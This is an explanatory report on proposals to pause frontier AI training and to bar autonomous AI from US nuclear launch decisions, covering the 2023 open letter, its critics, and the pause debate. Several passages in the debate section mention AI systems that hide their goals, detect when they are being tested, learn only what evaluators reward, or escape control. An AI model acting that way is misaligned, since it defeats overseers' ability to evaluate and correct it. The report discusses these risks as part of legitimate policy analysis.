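# Proposals to pause advanced AI development and to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions

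## What a moratorium on AI would stop, and the terms needed to follow the debate

A moratorium halts an activity, by agreement or by law, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Proposals for a moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That spring, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would forbid using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control.

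The letter concerned the development of a technology, however it might later be used, while the bill concerned only one possible government use of it. A halt to development prevents every later use of a system, harmful or useful. Developers, which in AI are mostly private companies in several countries, have to stop their work, and their customers lose whatever benefits the system would have provided. People lose much less under a ban on a single use. In the nuclear case, the ban would restrict one government, which already controls its own weapons, and AI companies could carry on as before.

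However, a use prohibition works only if somebody can recognise the forbidden use and prevent it. It also does not address dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use, such as a developer losing control of a system while testing it. People who want a general moratorium tend to worry about such dangers, so a list of forbidden uses would not satisfy them.

In US politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a halt to building data centres, or a freeze on state laws that regulate AI, which would restrain regulators rather than developers.

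### Training, deployment and compute

Training is the process that produces an AI model. A computer program gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Deployment is the next step, in which the developer puts the finished model to use, either by offering it to customers or by using it inside the company. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time, so the term covers different models from year to year.

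Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a laboratory uses 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and runs them for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

10^4 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^25 operations

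The figures are illustrative, but the European Union's AI Act uses the resulting total as a legal threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and it puts extra duties on the developer. This is a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which a rule applies. The three factors trade off against each other. Training would reach 10^25 operations in 15 days with twice as many chips, or in 300 days with a tenth as many, so a threshold on total operations also applies to a developer who trains slowly on a small cluster.

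Compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, when there is no model to test. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so after some years, models as capable as the ones a fixed threshold was meant to cover will fall below it. The rule also has to specify which operations count, since developers usually train a model in several stages and may start from one that someone else has trained.

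### Five questions for any moratorium

Any moratorium has to specify what it halts, what triggers the halt, whom it binds, how compliance is checked, and what ends it. A short public statement may specify only one or two of these, leaving readers to fill in the rest. This partly explains why people who sign the same text can disagree about what they signed.

A moratorium could halt training, deployment or both. If it halts only training, companies can keep selling existing models and building products around them. If it halts only deployment, a laboratory can still train a stronger model and use it internally, including for research on the next one. This internal use matters a good deal to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

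The trigger for a pause could be a date, a compute threshold, a test result that shows a dangerous ability, or an accident. A date is the simplest, but it is unrelated to what the models can do. A test result tracks the danger more closely, but it comes after at least some of the training, and someone has to design the test and be trusted to run it honestly.

A voluntary pause binds only the companies that agree to it, a national law binds every developer within one country's jurisdiction, and a treaty binds the states that join it. Each leaves out some developers, who can use the time to catch up or pull ahead. Compliance becomes harder to check as a pause covers more parties. A company can publish its own account of what it is training, and a government can demand records or send inspectors, but rival states would probably want evidence that does not depend on the other side's word.

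The last question is how the halt ends. A fixed date gives certainty, but the halt then expires even if nobody has used the time well. Requiring a condition instead, such as proof that a system is safe, ties the halt to its purpose, but the condition may be impossible to meet, or the parties may disagree about whether someone has met it.

News reports often confuse three kinds of proposal. A pause temporarily halts the training or deployment of AI systems above a stated level, whether developers adopt it voluntarily or a government requires it. Pacing deliberately slows development, with checks along the way, but doesn't stop it. For example, a laboratory might wait for an outside evaluation before each larger training run. A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. In practice, a pause can be hard to distinguish from a ban. A prohibition on superintelligence (AI that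 exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks) "until it is safe" is formally a pause, but it amounts to a ban for someone who believes that safety is unattainable.

### How a bill becomes law in the United States

Several of the proposals became bills in the US Congress, and their fate depended partly on procedure. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff, describes the usual process. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee may hold a hearing with witnesses. To advance the bill, it holds a markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills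 reach the floor. In the Senate, members can prolong debate more or less indefinitely, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must agree to identical text before the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Most bills never leave committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, so the chair chooses which to take up, and they rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to vote in favour. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a tracking database, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023–2024 and 275 completed, about 1.4 per cent. That share was unusually low. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) gives an average of more than 380 bills per Congress since 1989, but even 380 would have been only about 2 per cent of the measures introduced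 in 2023–2024.

Most bills fail even after one chamber has passed them. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the bills that the House passed and sent to the Senate in three successive Congresses from 2017, more than 700 in each. Between 56 and 61 per cent died in a Senate committee without a hearing, and 28 per cent became law under their own names. Death in committee is therefore weak evidence of how members would have voted on a bill's content, since they were usually never asked to vote on it.

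Bills also expire if they don't become law during the two-year Congress in which they were introduced. Every bill still unfinished on 3 January 2025 died that day, according to the University of Central Florida's library guide, *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*. To try again, a sponsor has to reintroduce the text in the new Congress, where it gets a new number and starts over at referral, no matter how far it got before. The present Congress ends in January 2027, and the AI bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 will expire then unless they pass first.

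Military provisions can also pass through Congress in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises defence spending, including the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programmes. Separate appropriations acts supply the money. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row for which Congress enacted a defence authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, and the Senate Armed Services Committee counts the 2026 act as the 65th. Partly because Congress passes the act so consistently, members use it as a vehicle for other legislation, even on subjects that belong to other committees, according to a companion Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025). A rule on AI in weapons falls within the act's subject, whereas a moratorium on civilian laboratories would have to be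 added as an unrelated provision.

The practice is becoming more common. Volden and Wiseman found that the share of House-passed bills whose text became law as part of a larger package, such as the NDAA, rose from 7 to 12 per cent over the three Congresses. Members can propose additions in committee or on the floor, and the House allowed 320 floor amendments for the fiscal 2027 act. When negotiators merge the House and Senate versions, they may still drop a provision that only one chamber adopted. The Armed Services committees also attach reports to their bills with instructions to the Pentagon. These instructions are not legally binding, though officials generally follow them, so a sentence about AI has less force in a committee report than in the act.

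The act is also not certain to pass on time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, a motion to limit debate on taking up the Senate's version had failed in the Senate, with 50 votes in favour when 60 are usually required.

### From a warning to a launch

The nuclear bill concerns a procedure that already relies on machines at many points. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform the president, and authorise and transmit a launch order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites an estimate that it includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

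*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how warning of a missile attack reaches the president. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost instantly. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Omaha and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Warning teams there report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can identify long-range missiles in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch. Meanwhile, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference and, if the threat appears real, the president.

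Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) states that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The president chooses from a book of prepared strike options, or asks for a new one if time allows, and proves his identity with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon command centre then converts his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and launch crews check its codes against a sealed card from their own safe. For land-based missiles, two-officer crews unlock the weapons and turn their keys together. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and two are enough to launch. Land-based missiles can launch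 about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile once it has launched.

Sensors and computers thus supply most of what the president knows, while people judge the warning, make the decision, authenticate the order and turn the keys. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, allowing for the mechanical steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. If the president orders a launch with no attack on the way, the order passes through the same command centre and crews but without the deadline. Knight-Boyle's interviewees expect officers would use the time to ask him why.

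## The March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter eight days later. The public saw it about a week after that, sooner than planned, because somebody had shared the embargoed text on social media. The institute's staff wrote the letter and, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in AI, and the heads of several non-profit groups. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute invited them to sign.

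### The argument and the demand

The institute began by arguing that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. It then asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones". It also asked whether they should build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation. It said laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The institute concluded that society should not leave such decisions to unelected technology executives, and that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

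The institute also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models. The institute said that this point had come.

The letter therefore asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols should ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

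Courts use that phrase for the proof needed to convict someone of a crime. As precedent for applying it to AI, the institute cited the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a lower standard, because a risk can be reasonable even when there is reasonable doubt that the product is safe. Regulators judge the risks of cars and medicines reasonable and allow their sale, for example, although some users will die from them. Developers often discover what a general-purpose model can do only after they have trained it, so it isn't obvious what evidence could meet the higher standard.

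The institute wanted researchers to turn to making current systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, among other things. It did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products from the market. In the FAQ, it called the demand specific and said it affected only "a very small pool of actors".

### What the letter left open

The letter specifies what it would halt, which is training but not deployment. It does not settle the other four questions that any moratorium has to answer.

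The letter does not name the companies that would have to comply. It calls on governments to step in as a fallback, but does not specify which governments or what legal powers they would use. It asks for a "verifiable" pause without giving a method of verification. It is also unclear when the pause would end. Six months is a minimum, and the institute later explained that it wanted laboratories to pause until they had protocols to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. If nobody could write such protocols, the pause would have been indefinite.

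The hardest part of the proposal to define was which systems it covered, because there is no standard unit for measuring whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what the phrase covered. The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy for a system's power, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

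The letter could not have taken a compute limit from GPT-4 either, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train the model. The institute relied on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, who put GPT-4's training compute at about eight times that of the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and about 70 times that of GPT-3. If this estimate was right, the pause would have stopped OpenAI's next model while its competitors could still have trained models several times larger than any they had built. Those competitors would also have had to guess the limit, because only OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4 had taken.

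Even an exact figure would have missed some gains in ability. In the weeks around the letter, OpenAI was connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plug-ins, which let it do more, such as order food or book travel, without a new training run.

### The companion paper

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April, gives more detail than the letter on what governments should do. Of its seven recommendations, the one closest to the letter concerns computing power. Governments would require a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone could access large amounts of specialised computing power. They would monitor data centres, and chips would carry firmware that alerted regulators to unauthorised training runs. Hardware suppliers and cloud providers would have to check their customers' identities, because companies had already got round US export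 controls by renting chips through the cloud.

Accredited outside auditors would have to certify any general-purpose model, or any model trained with a large amount of compute, before a developer could deploy it. They would test, among other things, whether people could turn it into a weapon. The European Union's draft AI Act already required some assessments before deployment. The United States had a voluntary framework, and the institute objected that it let an organisation simply "accept" the risks it created for everyone else.

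The institute also wanted national AI agencies with enforcement powers, and strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, who would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Developers would have to watermark their models so that they could trace leaks, which Meta could not do when its LLaMA model appeared online that March. The institute called for public funding of safety research, citing an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked on it full time, while private investment in AI was nearly $100 billion in 2022. Its last recommendation was standards to help people recognise AI-generated content and know when they were talking to a chatbot.

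Legislatures could adopt most of this programme without a pause. A liability law, for example, works just as well while laboratories continue training, and unlike the pause it would cover products already on sale. The institute conceded that governments might not finish in six months but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they worked.

### Who signed, and why

The signatories included Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; Emad Mostaque, who headed the image-generation company Stability AI; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio and Russell, who had advised on the letter, signed it too. The institute's list of prominent signatories also includes three research scientists from DeepMind, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the economist Daron Acemoglu, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

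Some early signatures were fake. Pranksters had entered the names of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the letter. The institute then began verifying each new signatory, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The article also reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made the foundation its largest listed donor. Some critics took this as a reason to distrust the campaign.

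A copy of the letter made on 5 May 2023 shows 27,565 signatures, and by September the institute claimed more than 30,000. However, the published totals are inconsistent. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, had already reported over 30,000 on 31 March, but the companion paper gave "over 20,000" in April. The higher figures may have included names that the institute had not yet checked.

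For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the signatories why they had signed. The two students wrote the study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions, speaking to 21 signatories in person, while the others filled in a form or wrote back.

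Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the names at the top to give the letter public impact. One signatory admitted to not having read the whole text.

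The interviewees wanted the letter to attract attention. All of them seem to have hoped to improve the public's understanding of AI, and many wanted regulators to act. Some hoped to help developers who wanted to slow down but feared falling behind competitors. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to build human-level AI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

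All of them agreed that AI was developing too fast. Many were more troubled by misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies than by extinction. They disagreed widely about remedies. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop anything beyond GPT-4, and that even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction was reason enough to give up powerful AI.

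Only about a quarter of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec approached took part, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves, so the study does not show what share of all signatories held these views. Still, not every signature can be counted as support for the pause. Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a similar reason six months later, saying he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people would respond.

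### The critics and the institute's replies

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was the first work the institute cited as evidence of AI's risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote it, and all four rejected the letter. In a reply for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media. But they thought that "powerful digital minds" were imaginary, and that talk of them drew attention away from harm companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

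They also objected to the letter's language, arguing that describing software as a mind encourages people to trust its output and shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products generate. They argued that business decisions drove the race to develop AI and that regulation could change those decisions, so society could do more than adjust the pace.

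In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan countered each danger in the letter with a present problem. They argued that propagandists already had language models good enough to write disinformation, but that the hard part had always been getting people to see it. They saw a greater danger in ordinary users trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles, and its editors later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to shift power from workers to companies more than to make all workers obsolete. They also worried more about hackers hijacking AI assistants than about machines taking over civilisation.

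Critics pointed out that a pause on new models would do nothing about models already in use. The letter asked labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The critics thought the proposal might even help the companies by advertising their products as extraordinarily powerful and giving them a reason to keep the details secret.

Their other objection was that governments cannot contain AI the way they contain nuclear weapons. Language models are far cheaper to build, many people know how to build them, and a compressed version of LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop. They recommended product-safety and consumer-protection rules for each use instead. The laptop example weakens the letter's case less than it seems to, because the pause covered only the training of models beyond GPT-4, which nobody could do on a laptop. The objection is stronger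 against a long pause, because the cost of building equally capable models would fall in the meantime.

In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute replied that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. It saw no conflict between working on these harms and preparing for more powerful systems. It answered the charge of hype by saying that many leading scientists considered human-level AI achievable and that several companies were openly trying to build it. The institute admitted it might be wrong, but thought the consequences would be profound if it was right.

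The two sides therefore agreed on much of the regulation. They disagreed about whether worrying about future systems draws political attention away from present harms, and neither offered much evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it did, and called the pause a feel-good measure that distracted from hard choices, such as taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

Other critics were more optimistic about the technology. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued that a pause would hold back systems that were already helping people in education, health care and food. He also saw no realistic way to carry one out unless governments enforced it, and thought it would be "awful innovation policy" for governments to halt technologies they did not understand, as Fortune (2023) reported. LeCun, who discussed the letter with him in an online broadcast in April, compared a delay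 in research to a new wave of obscurantism. He was willing to regulate products that reach the public but saw no sense in regulating research and development, which is where people learn to make the technology safer. The letter proposed nearly the opposite, a halt to training new models that would have left existing products on sale.

At an MIT event on 13 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with parts of the letter and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between training the model and releasing it. But he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). An earlier draft had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, but it was not and did not plan to "for some time", as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports. He added that OpenAI was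 building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out. Altman had an obvious interest in avoiding a pause, but on this point his criticism resembled that of Kapoor and Narayanan, who also expected many new risks to come from how developers connected existing models to other software.

Other critics feared that a pause would let foreign competitors catch up. The institute replied in the FAQ that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by being first to launch a system that might prove uncontrollable. But it also accepted there that the work it wanted done would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its argument about the short length of the pause works only if the pause ends on time, and the letter's safety standard would have made that difficult.

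The institute cited as a precedent the 1970s halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists resumed the experiments under rules they had worked out at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. The institute also suggested that AI companies might welcome a pause, since a commitment by all of them would remove the pressure each felt to keep up with the others. The letter's critics and defenders had only begun to debate whether a halt would make AI safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, explained in TIME that he refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

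### What the laboratories did next

No major laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 that spring, but by its own account it had not been training one when the letter appeared either. Without any checks on a voluntary pause, outsiders could hardly have told whether OpenAI was observing it or was simply between large training runs. Google continued work on its next model, Gemini, which The Decoder (2023) described in June as under development for a wide range of products.

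Musk, the most famous signatory, started a competing AI company. In April, within weeks of signing, he talked publicly about building a chatbot called "TruthGPT", and in July he announced the company, xAI. Critics took this as proof that he had wanted time to catch up. His motives are hard to establish, and he could have believed both that everyone should stop and that he should have his own laboratory if nobody did. His signature had not committed him to anything, because the letter asked for a collective pause, which never happened.

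On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It urged the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a "global priority", and it named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind current AI. None of these three was among the prominent signatories of the March letter.

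The statement described a graver danger than most of the letter's signatories had in mind when Struckman and Kupiec interviewed them, but it included no call for a pause or any other specific measure, so the head of a laboratory could sign it and continue training. The Future of Life Institute (2023) remarked on the same day that, although the laboratories acknowledged the danger, there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had if anything intensified.

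Critics of the letter also objected to the statement. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it, not from the technology itself.

The six months ran out in September. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, listed developments since March in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act. All of these concerned regulation, which many of the interviewed signatories had hoped for. The letter was only one of several possible causes, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject and the EU had begun drafting its law before the letter.

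Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had signed the letter, was more critical, writing that there had been much talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws, and that no major technology company had committed to disclosing its training data. By then, the institute was asking governments to register large concentrations of computing power and to license the deployment of powerful systems.

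## Whether a pause would make AI safer

The Future of Life Institute largely assumed that six months without larger models would reduce the danger. Three months before the institute's letter, Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had asked people worried about AI to start considering whether to slow it down. Many of them hoped to build a safe system before somebody else built a dangerous one. Grace thought that trying to prevent the dangerous system was at least as obvious an approach, as long as nobody knew how dangerous it would be.

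In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, hosted a debate on whether to push for a pause. Most participants thought AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. None defended the letter's request for a six-month pause starting immediately. Some preferred a short pause just before AI became dangerous, or a pause until governments had set up a regulator. Others wanted an indefinite stop, and a few expected any pause to do harm.

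The case for a pause has four premises:

1. Developers are learning to build more capable AI faster than anyone is learning to understand and control it.
2. A pause would hold back capability more than it held back safety research.
3. People would use the extra time well, both for research and for building institutions such as a regulator.
4. Some mistakes with powerful AI would be irreversible, so society cannot count on learning from them.

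Someone can accept most of this argument and still oppose a pause. For example, a researcher who thinks AI is very dangerous, but who can study the danger only in the newest models, would reject the second premise.

### Whether control is falling behind

Growth in AI capability is fairly easy to document. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch's index of model abilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models. Control is harder to measure, and the debate in 2023 was partly about what should count as progress.

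Nora Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She denied that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was behind at all. Her main evidence was that reinforcement learning from human feedback had turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. In the discussion below the essay, Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent.

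A reader replied that the training had only taught the models to play a nicer character. Most alignment researchers had always expected advanced AI to become good at working out what people want, but they still considered it dangerous because a system can understand a goal without adopting it. A model's good behaviour is useful evidence about ordinary use, but developers cannot tell from it whether a system shares their goals or has learned what its evaluators reward. These two kinds of system might behave differently once they had the power to do so. The first premise is therefore much harder to establish than one would think from the growth figures.

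The participants also disagreed about how permanent a mistake would be. One reader argued that a very capable AI would need racks of specialised chips, so if it escaped, the authorities could look for it in the few data centres large enough to run it. David Manheim, who defended international limits in the debate, thought a hostile superintelligence would almost certainly destroy the world once it escaped. The reader's argument depends on AI continuing to need so much hardware, and on the data centres' owners noticing the AI in time and being able to switch it off.

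### Whether safety research needs newer models

Belrose's main objection was that a pause would set back alignment research. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she argued, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and in her view most of the results were useless or misleading. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and plausible but false ideas to become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

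One reader pointed out that the failure of the older approach does not show that the newer one works. If alignment is extremely hard, early attempts would probably have failed anyway. The historical comparison is also flawed because researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, whereas researchers during a pause would keep every model already trained. In September 2023 that included GPT-4, which had been public for six months. Researchers could have spent years studying how it produced its answers and still had more to learn.

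The objection is stronger for dangers that appear only in more capable systems. For instance, researchers who study a model that cannot detect testing will learn little about one that can. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds this into a model of when to pause. He expects moderate progress on safety before superintelligence is possible, because researchers must work on weaker systems and guess what the eventual one will be like. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, after which the easier problems run out. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

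Several debaters in 2023 had favoured something similar. A late pause would use the time when it is most useful, but developers might recognise the moment only after it had passed. The dangerous system would also already exist, and halting deployment would not prevent its developer from losing control of it during the tests or somebody from stealing it. A single company could carry out such a pause by giving up some of its lead over competitors, but Bostrom estimates that the current lead is only a few months. That would cover the period of very rapid progress but not the year after it.

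Bostrom also models how tests could guide the decision to launch. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. In his model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five. If no safety work is done between tests, Bayes' rule lowers the average estimate to about 20 per cent after one pass and 12 per cent after two. A few such tests can therefore reveal that a system is very dangerous, but passing them does not show that a system is safe. A developer who responds to the results, launching sooner after passes and later after failures, can still do better than one who waits for a fixed date.

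AI systems may also do part of the safety research, as Bostrom assumes they will in his period of rapid progress. If they can, research should speed up as models improve, which favours a later pause. Researchers could still use existing models during a halt to training, so how much the halt would slow their work depends on how much better the next model would be at it. People would also have to check the results. If they suspect a system of hiding its goals, they cannot simply trust its research on detecting hidden goals. Bostrom assumes his rates of progress rather than measuring them, so his model can show when a late pause would be worthwhile but not that the rapid progress would happen.

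Whether people would use the time well depends partly on politics. In the discussion, Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, because he had never proposed a halt followed by a return to normal. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws on AI companies at once, and then to agree on international rules that would allow powerful systems only if they were shown to be safe. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap would not bring about the permanent rules, and that without them the world would get only a temporary pause by some countries. Her concern was reasonable, because the letter's six months passed without such rules, though there was also no pause to test whether one would have helped.

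### Compute overhang

A pause could also make the following period more dangerous through a compute overhang, which is computing power that accumulates while training is restricted and that developers could use all at once afterwards. It would build up in the following way:

1. A rule forbids training runs larger than the largest one so far.
2. Manufacturers continue to make AI chips, and developers continue to buy them, perhaps to run existing models for customers.
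3. Chips also improve, so the same money buys more computing power than before.
4. When the halt ends, a developer uses the accumulated chips for a run much larger than any before it.

The size of the jump depends on the trend and the length of the halt. If the largest training run would otherwise have grown fivefold in a year, then after half a year it would have grown by the square root of five:

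5^0.5 ≈ 2.2

The first large run after a six-month halt could therefore use about 2.2 times as much compute as the largest run before it. Epoch AI's range for yearly growth is four to six times, which would put the increase between 2.0 and 2.4 times. At fivefold yearly growth, the increase would be 5 times after a one-year halt and 25 times after a two-year halt.

Such a jump would only return developers to the old trend. The danger is that they would get there in one step, without the intermediate models in which they might have noticed a problem while it was still small. Society would also have less time to adapt to each new ability. Ben Cottier estimates that GPT-4 was about an eightfold jump over the next largest model, and that jump happened without a pause. By comparison, a factor of 2.2 is modest, while a factor of 25 would be extraordinary.

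The example assumes that everything behind the fivefold growth continues during the halt, but only part of it accumulates. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If the total stock of chips grows at the same rate, it increases 1.6 times in six months. The remaining factor of 1.4 would have to come from using a larger share of the chips for one run or from running them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. But developers can't stockpile training time during a halt as they can chips, and a longer run also delays the result.

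The overhang would be smaller if developers bought fewer chips. According to Epoch's figures, the performance a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, so if developers kept the budget for their largest run constant during a six-month halt, it would buy only about 1.2 times as much compute at the end. A short halt probably would not reduce purchases that far, because the largest data centres take about two years to build and companies would finish those already under construction. A long halt might discourage investors, but it would also leave more time for chips to accumulate.

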